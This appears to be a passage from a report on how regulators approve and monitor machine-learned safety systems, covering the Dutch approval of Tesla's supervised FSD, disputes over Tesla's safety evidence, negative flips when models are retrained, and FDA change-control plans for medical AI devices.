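When Regulation No. 185 was adopted, UN News reported that it would take effect in about a month. That would be unusually fast under the 1958 agreement, which gives governments six months to object to a new regulation. The UN's rules on automated lane keeping passed in June 2020 and took effect the following January. On the same timetable, Regulation No. 185 would take effect around January 2027.

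The EU already uses this approach. Its regulation on fully automated vehicles, available on EUR-Lex, requires documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk, as well as performance tests.

### Self-certification in the United States

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves a car before it goes on sale. Most of these standards concern equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and order a recall if it finds a safety defect. States may also require permits for driverless cars, as California does.

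Federal certification doesn't require a company to show anyone its training data, its model or a safety case. Outsiders learn about a driving system's safety mainly from crashes. This evidence can be strong, as Waymo's record shows, but it is available only after the public has shared the road with the cars.

The UN vote did not change this. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member of the 1998 agreement is expected to begin adopting some or all of a new regulation, but can decline if it explains why in writing. In January, the agency had asked for comments on whether the draft conflicted with US standards and how it might affect innovation.

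### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, uses neural networks to steer, accelerate and brake on motorways and city streets while a human driver watches. On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW became the first in Europe to approve it. The new rules for driverless cars do not cover FSD because it needs a driver, but its approval is the best recent example of how an authority examines a learned driving system.

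RDW assessed Tesla's FSD under UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance. EU rules allow hands-free systems only on motorways, so Tesla also needed an exemption for new technology. According to Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, an exempted system must be at least as safe as one that meets the ordinary rules. A country can approve such a system for its own roads, and the other member states then vote on whether to allow it throughout the EU.

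RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, from June, gives the fullest official account of the tests. Over 18 months, the agency spent more than 3,000 hours on test tracks and public roads and completed more than 1,000 test runs, some in heavy city traffic and extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving with FSD in Europe. It compared test vehicles with FSD to recent Teslas without it, checked how Tesla had collected the data, and had its own experts review the statistics.

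The review was substantial, but 1.8 million kilometres is too few to establish a crash rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a car would need to drive 6.3 million kilometres without an injury to show even that its injury rate matches that of human drivers. Even if FSD passed all 1,000 test runs, the rule of three would show only that it fails in fewer than about 0.3% of similar runs. RDW has not said how many FSD passed.

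RDW's account describes tests of the car and data from driving. It does not mention the examples Tesla used to train the networks, or any attempt to inspect the networks themselves. In AMLAS terms, RDW has described evidence for verification and deployment but none for data management or learning.

By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system in the Netherlands without "any relevant incidents", according to RDW. At average US rates, human drivers would have about 11 reported injuries and 0.16 deaths over that distance. The record is encouraging about injuries if RDW counts every injury crash as relevant, which it does not make clear, but it provides almost no evidence about deaths.

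### The driver as part of the system

RDW stresses that a car with FSD is not self-driving. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but they remain responsible and must be ready to take over immediately. Sensors check that their eyes are on the road. If a driver keeps looking away, the system gives warnings and eventually becomes temporarily unavailable. Popa (2026) reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that Dutch drivers must also complete a tutorial and a quiz before they can switch the system on.

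With FSD, the driver does the job of the monitor and the backup in a Simplex design. A safety case for FSD therefore depends on the claim that drivers will notice and correct its mistakes in time, which is hard to support. Finland's regulator questioned whether drivers could safely regain control after a sudden mistake.

Improving the network can also make the driver less reliable, because people pay less attention to a system that rarely goes wrong. Popa describes an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of Tesla owners asleep or distracted at the wheel. Some owners had defeated the camera with sunglasses or photographs of themselves. One, who admitted to sleeping while the car drove, said the taboo had faded as the system got better. The 13 drivers whom police cited were in California, but there is no obvious reason why European drivers would be less prone to boredom. RDW warns that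 the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable, but that warning concerns the software.

### How other countries responded

Some regulators had doubts from the start. Reuters' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026) describes emails in which a Swedish investigator was "quite surprised" that Tesla let the system exceed speed limits, and a Finnish official questioned hands-free driving on icy roads. Others were impressed, including a Danish regulator who thought the cars did very well in Copenhagen's rush hour.

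By September, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia had accepted the Dutch certificate without testing the system themselves, according to Popa. France refused in July because of speeding and weak checks on the driver's attention.

Tesla then asked to reduce how far the system can exceed the speed limit, and RDW approved the change in November (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Where the limit is 50 km/h, the maximum speed allowed fell from 75 km/h to 55. Finland approved the system eight days later. Germany's transport minister had already backed EU approval in October, and France announced on 4 December that it would vote yes (Loupia, 2026, *La France votera pour la conduite assistée de Tesla dans l'UE*).

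Tesla's system, which the company has renamed Tesla Assisted Driving, needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population, for EU-wide approval. The *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, gives 15 December as a possible date for the vote. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* adds that the European Commission wants further safety changes before the system is approved.

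### Can the maker choose its own evidence?

A maker writes its own safety case and knows far more about its system than any reviewer, so it can easily present favourable results and leave out the rest.

Safety cases have failed in this way before. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the safety case had missed the danger that led to the fire. The people responsible had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for over 30 years. The independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, approved the work without checking it properly.

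A company's choice of comparison can affect its safety statistics. Kirkham and Mannes report in *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* that Tesla compared the rate of crashes severe enough to set off an airbag in its cars with a US rate that included much milder crashes. It also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older. Tesla used such figures in a presentation to Swedish regulators to suggest that Full Self-Driving could have saved 32,000 lives.

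Tesla also sent regulators a European study. Seven traffic-safety researchers examined it for a Reuters investigation, *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (Claims Journal, 2026). The study compared FSD cars driven by Tesla's professional test drivers with Teslas driven by ordinary owners. The FSD cars had not driven far enough to compare crashes, so Tesla used other measures, such as honking, hard braking and how rarely drivers used their indicators. The researchers considered honking and indicator use poor measures of danger. Hard braking is a better measure, but its link to crashes is uncertain. They concluded that the study contained no evidence that FSD prevents fatal crashes.

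Even a large set of collision data can be hard to interpret. Reuters' *Tesla touts European supervised self-driving safety data ahead of EU vote* reports that Tesla counted 12 collisions with FSD and 627 with manual driving in five European countries between April and August. If the manually driven cars covered about 52 times the distance, the two collision rates would be the same. Even if the rate with FSD was lower, the reason could be that drivers switch it on where driving is easy, or that they prevent crashes by taking over. An assessor needs the distances, road types and number of takeovers to judge between these explanations.

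Defenders of safety cases reply that approval doesn't depend on the maker's word. RDW says it audited the data Tesla collected during testing and does not rely on marketing claims or outside statistics. An assessor who chooses the tests can also uncover selective reporting. Suppose a maker tests its car in 500 scenarios, the car fails in 20, and the maker reports only the successes. An assessor who repeats 50 scenarios chosen at random from all 500 has an 88% chance of including at least one of the failures.

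An assessor that only repeats the maker's scenarios cannot find failures in situations the maker did not list, even if the maker is honest. The assessor also has to add its own scenarios, and records of the training data would be one of the best guides to choosing them.

The draft UN guidance addresses some of these weaknesses. Under it, makers should test with a range of likely users rather than only engineers, which would exclude a study like Tesla's. But a European Commission proposal removed references to statistical methods from the guidance on how many fallback tests are enough. Makers would instead explain the number they chose.

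Independent challenge also requires an assessor who can resist pressure. The emails obtained by Reuters show that Tesla repeatedly tried to make RDW's review less intensive and had some success in setting the terms of the tests. Five regulation experts who read them had concerns about the agency's impartiality. RDW replied that contact with manufacturers is routine and does not affect its independence. The emails weaken the case for accepting RDW's conclusion without seeing the evidence, though they do not show that the conclusion was wrong.

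Many countries will have to rely on approvals granted by another country's authority. Under the new UN regulation, the requirements on expertise apply only to the authority that grants an approval, not to those that recognise it, as the British representative explained during the drafting. Mutual recognition saves dozens of countries from repeating the same tests, but one weak review can then put a system on the roads in all of them.

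The EU vote has given other governments a chance to challenge the Dutch findings, and the lower speeding margin suggests that this had some effect. However, anyone in the car can see speeding on the dashboard. A Belgian safety group reported in September that FSD often misreads speed limits, which people in the car can also see. A rare failure to detect a certain kind of pedestrian is much harder to find by riding in the car.

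RDW has not released the test results, so outside experts cannot check them for such faults. In Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret*, the agency cites its duty to protect manufacturers' confidential information. Tesla had pressed for secrecy since late 2024. Regulators in six other countries also refused to release data. RDW said in April that FSD was safer than other driver assistance systems and in June that it was "at least as safe", but published no figures to support either statement.

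Some secrecy is reasonable, since competitors could learn from Tesla's software or its training footage. But publishing how many test runs the car failed, and how RDW defines a failure, would reveal neither. Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety at the University of Leeds who has worked on European rules for automated driving, told Reuters he saw no reason to keep the details of the tests and the car's performance from the public.

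## What happens to an approval when the model is retrained?

An authority approves the version of a system that it examined. Makers of learned systems keep collecting data and retraining, so they may soon want to install a version that the authority has not examined. Someone then has to decide how much of the evidence for the approved version still applies to the new one.

### Why retraining is not a small change

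If an aircraft maker raises the threshold for the landing-gear warning from 500 feet to 600, engineers search the program for every instruction that reads it and use the traceability records to find which requirements and tests depend on it. They can tell from the code that the warning will behave as before above 600 feet and below 500, so they concentrate on the heights in between and rerun the old tests as a precaution. Engineers can miss something, as HETE-2's programmers did when they overlooked several places that used an old data format, but those places were in the code, where a reviewer could find them.

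Retraining has no such boundary, even in a very simple model. The straight line that best fits the examples (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) is y = x, which predicts 0 at x = 0. If an engineer adds the example (3, 0), the best fit by least squares becomes y = 0.6 + 0.1x, and the prediction at x = 0 rises to 0.6. The new example is at the other end of the range, but it changes this prediction because every prediction depends on the same slope and intercept. A neural network is much more flexible, so a new example often affects its outputs for similar inputs most. But its outputs still share weights, and engineers cannot work out from the new training images which old outputs will stay the same.

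### The same score with different mistakes

Suppose the old and new versions of a detector each make 100 errors on the same 10,000 test cases.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,840 | 60 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 |

Both versions have an error rate of 1%, but the new one fails on 60 cases that the old one handled. Researchers call these negative flips, and *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as their share of all cases, here 0.6%. Cases that go from wrong to right are positive flips. The two rates are linked to the error rates by

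new error rate = old error rate + negative flips − positive flips

A test that reports only error rates gives the same result whether retraining changes nothing or makes 60 correct outputs wrong and 60 wrong outputs correct. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) illustrates this with two updates that have the same net effect, although one causes new failures in one case in ten and the other in three in ten.

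Where the flips occur matters too. If all 60 are among 200 pictures of cyclists at night, the new version misses at least 30% of those cyclists. Users may also have learned where they can rely on the old version. A radiologist who has stopped double-checking a certain kind of scan won't know to start again.

*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) tested language models by rerunning old tests after each change, as is done with software, and found that negative flips, where the new model fails on an input the old one handled correctly, were prevalent. Adding data does not prevent them. In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023), fine-tuning the original model again on the old and new data together made it more accurate but produced a high rate of negative flips.

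Developers can't safely limit their retesting to low-confidence cases because, as *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) points out, an update can reverse even confident, correct answers. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for signs that would predict which correct answers a language model would lose in an update, and found none that worked in general. A new version can also become more fragile without failing any of the old tests. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes inputs that both versions get right, but that only the new version gets wrong after a slight alteration.

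Blending the old weights with the new ones can reduce flips. *RAGFlip* (2026), which measures flips in document-search models, reports that researchers have used this method to reduce losses while keeping the gains of the update.

### Approving changes in advance

Medical devices have the most developed procedure for updates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises them, normally requires a new application for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. As RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* explains, a 2022 law lets the maker instead include a predetermined change control plan in its application, so that the FDA reviews the future changes together with the device. The agency issued the current edition of its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

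One of the examples in the FDA's December 2024 edition is an intensive care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. A plan for it might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A few specific changes, how often they will happen, and whether every hospital gets the same version | Retrain on more data to reduce false alarms |
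| Modification protocol | How the maker will manage data, retrain, test and release, with pass marks set in advance | False alarms fall significantly, and sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original's |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others | Staff ignore fewer alarms, but the monitor might miss a patient |

If the retrained monitor passes, the maker can release it without a new application. If it fails and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker records the result and does not release the change.

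If the retrained monitor can predict instability before it begins, the maker needs a new application to claim this ability, because the plan contained no test for it. In another example, the maker of ventilator software needs a new application because it has to establish the right answers by a different method from the one it planned. The FDA can take legal action against a maker that departs from its plan.

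The FDA wants each new version compared with both the original and the version before it, because small losses could otherwise accumulate. If two updates each lowered sensitivity by 4 percentage points, both would pass a 5-point limit against their predecessors, but the second would be 8 points below the original. The FDA also raises an issue close to negative flips when it asks whether the maker will rerun earlier patients' data on the new version, and whether it will tell patients if their results change in a way that matters.

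Other countries may adopt similar rules. In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* to help its members write them.

### What the FDA asks about the data

When the FDA approves a plan, the maker may not yet have collected the data for retraining, so the agency has to judge the maker's procedure for obtaining good data. It asks which patients the maker will include, how they will be distributed by age, sex, race and disease severity, and how many hospitals they will come from. It also asks who decides the right answer for each case, how uncertain those answers are, when the maker will discard obsolete data, and what prevents tampering with the dataset. Developers must not have access to the test data while they build the model, and the test data should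 generally come from different hospitals than the training data.

A good answer to these questions makes gaps less likely, but it doesn't show the agency what the network will learn from the examples, so most of the protection has to come from the tests and their pass marks.

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found such plans in 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, or about 17%. More than half of the 28 were in radiology. A company press release carried by PR Urgent News, *New FDA Data Requirements for AI-Enabled SaMD* (2026), says that 1,451 AI devices had been authorised by the end of 2025, including a record 295 that year.

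The public learns much less than the FDA about the patients whose data were used for these devices. Of the 168 public summaries from 2024, 73 gave figures on sex and 26 on race or ethnicity. More than half gave neither. The makers may have given the FDA this information in confidence, so the omissions do not show that the data were unbalanced. But a hospital cannot tell from a summary without these figures whether the device suits its patients, or whether an update has changed that.

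### A published update

Fibresolve reads chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024, along with a plan for future changes. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) describe the second version, made under that plan, in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. Several of them work for IMVARIA, which makes the device. The update keeps the original network and adds a second one that also takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity into account. If any of these is missing, the device uses the original network alone.

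The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| IPF found, out of 83 patients who had it | 34 | 37 |
| IPF ruled out, out of 217 patients who did not | 188 | 191 |
| Correct answers in total | 222 | 228 |

The versions disagreed on 10 patients. Because version 2 got six more right overall, it must have corrected eight errors and made two new ones. The results for the 137 scans of the quality the device is meant for imply that both new errors were among those scans. Two in 300 is a low rate, probably in part because the original network still contributes to every answer. With so few patients, though, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2%.

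The plan required evidence that the new version's sensitivity and specificity (the shares of patients with and without IPF that it classifies correctly) were less than 10 percentage points below the original's. Among 1,000 patients with IPF, a version just inside this generous margin could miss nearly 100 more than the original. The plan also required the new version to meet the performance targets set for the original, which limits how far performance could fall.

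The 300 patients were the same ones whose results had supported the original authorisation, so this was not a new independent test, as Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge. Reusing the test set makes the comparison cheap and precise, but developers may start to fit the model to it. The FDA asks makers how they will prevent this.

### Freezing the model or watching it in use

Aviation avoids some of these problems by starting with frozen models. The FDA, by contrast, is willing to consider plans that let software install updates automatically, and suggests that makers set firm limits on what these updates can change.

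A frozen network has no negative flips, but it can become less safe as the conditions it operates in change. Airports replace their lights, hospitals buy new scanners, and new kinds of vehicle appear on the roads. The longer the maker waits to retrain the network, the further these conditions may drift from its training data.

The UN's new regulations for driverless cars put more weight on what happens after approval, when makers must monitor their cars and report to the authorities. These reports are much more useful if they identify the software version. If a tenth of the cars run a new release and crash twice as often as the others, the fleet-wide crash rate rises by only 10%, which can be easy to miss.

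*From Bench to Bedside* describes the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance for medical devices, which covers monitoring for changes in the data. An FDA official said in April 2026 that the agency planned to finalise it, MedTech Dive reported. In October, AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

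### How monitoring detects a shift

The quickest kind of monitoring doesn't require the maker to know the correct answers. The maker compares recent inputs, such as patients' ages or the brightness of images, with those in the test data, or tracks how often the model gives each output.

Both versions of Fibresolve reported IPF in 63 of the 300 patients, or 21%. If a hospital with similar patients scans 200 people a month, the device should report IPF about 42 times, and that figure will typically vary by about 6 by chance. A month with 65 reports would be a clear sign that something had changed, but the hospital could not tell from the count alone whether the cause was a fault or a new clinic that sends sicker patients.

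Small groups are harder to monitor. Suppose the hospital buys a scanner that takes 5% of its scans, and the device never reports IPF on images from it. The monthly total falls from 42 to about 40, which nobody would notice. If the hospital tracks each scanner separately, it will see no reports from the new scanner's 10 scans in the first month, which would happen by chance about one time in ten. After three months and 30 scans, the probability of seeing no reports by chance is less than one in a thousand. Monitoring by group works well, but only for groups the hospital thought to track.

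Some shifts leave the inputs and outputs looking normal. For example, if doctors revise the definition of a disease, the same scan may need a different answer. The maker has to compare the model's answers with the correct ones to detect such a shift.

### Correct answers that arrive late or never

In the Fibresolve study, the median time from first assessment to final diagnosis was 213 days. If a hospital scans 50 patients a month, it will have used a new version of the model on about 350 people before half of the first month's patients have a final diagnosis to check the model against.

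For other patients, the maker may never get a confirmed diagnosis to check the device against. Surgeons had taken tissue from about 95% of the patients in the study, which made the diagnoses unusually reliable. Fibresolve is meant to inform doctors before they order invasive tests, so if it succeeds, fewer patients will have a biopsy and the maker will have fewer reliable diagnoses for checking its output. Doctors may also lean towards the device's answer when they make the final diagnosis, in which case its mistakes would be recorded as successes. The FDA asks makers how they will track wrong diagnoses that do not cause a reportable injury, and whether errors in the reference diagnosis tend to coincide with the device's own.

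Driving gives faster feedback about crashes but little about near misses, because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian on the pavement usually drives on without consequence. Engineers learn of the error only if they review the recording or another sensor contradicts the camera.

### How much of the old record carries over?

A maker can use the old version's record to work out how high the retrained version's error rate could be. The new error rate cannot exceed the old one plus the negative flip rate, which is the share of inputs that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. The maker therefore needs an upper limit on both the old error rate and the negative flip rate.

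For example, suppose the old version of a device has read a million scans without a serious error. By the rule of three, its rate of such errors is below 3 per million. The maker then runs the new version on 30,000 stored scans and finds no serious new errors, which puts the rate of serious negative flips below 100 per million. The new version's rate is therefore below 103 per million. Nearly all of that figure comes from the replay, so the long record hardly helps. If the maker replayed all million scans and again found no new errors, the limit would fall to 6 per million. (Each limit holds with 95% confidence, so their sum holds with at least 90%.)

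After a replay, experts need to review only the scans on which the versions disagree. At Fibresolve's rate of one disagreement in 30, a replay of 30,000 scans would leave 1,000 to check. The result applies only to future scans that resemble the stored ones, and it does not show whether the new version has become more fragile.

Testing a retrained model on recordings works less well for cars. If the new version would have steered differently, the recording no longer shows what the cameras would have seen next, so engineers have to continue the scene in a simulator. Evidence carries over best for parts that retraining does not change, such as a separately verified monitor and backup.

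In the US, a maker can often get a device authorised by showing that it is equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, US law requires the maker to compare the new device with the version the FDA reviewed before any changes under the plan, unless the agency has since cleared the updated version in a new application.

### Does staged release answer the objection to monitoring?

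Monitoring finds a fault only after it has occurred in use, when someone may already be hurt. Patients and pedestrians would in effect be test subjects for each new version. Defenders of frequent updates reply that a maker can release a version to a few users first, watch the results, and return to the old version if something goes wrong. The FDA asks makers whether they have criteria and a plan for such a rollback.

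Staged release works well against moderately common faults. Suppose a fleet drives 50 million miles every three months, as Waymo's recently did, and a new release causes one extra serious crash per million miles. If every car gets the release at once, about 50 extra crashes are expected in the first three months. If only 1% of the cars get it, the expected number is 0.5, and there is a 61% chance that no such crash occurs and the maker goes on to the next stage. With 10% of the cars, five are expected, and the maker will almost certainly see at least one. In that case, staged release prevents most of the harm, but not all of it.

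A staged release is much less likely to reveal rare faults. If the release causes one extra death per 100 million miles, the two stages together have only about a 5% chance of revealing it. The method is also weaker when the correct answers take a long time to arrive. For example, a three-month first stage would end before half of Fibresolve's patients had a final diagnosis.

The maker of a device that only reads images can test a new version more safely by running it in the background beside the old one, showing doctors only the old version's answers, and having experts review the disagreements. This exposes no patient to the new version's mistakes. A car's new software can also run in the background, but this cannot show how other drivers would have reacted to its steering.

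Keeping the old version also harms people. Fibresolve's update corrected eight errors for every two it introduced, and patients like those eight would have kept getting wrong answers while a regulator considered a full application. But the people who benefit from an update are not always the ones who bear its risk. A hospital may be able to decline a new version of its software, but pedestrians cannot choose whether they encounter a newly updated car. That is a good reason to require replay, simulation and silent running before the first stage, and to use staged release only to find faults that these methods cannot reveal.
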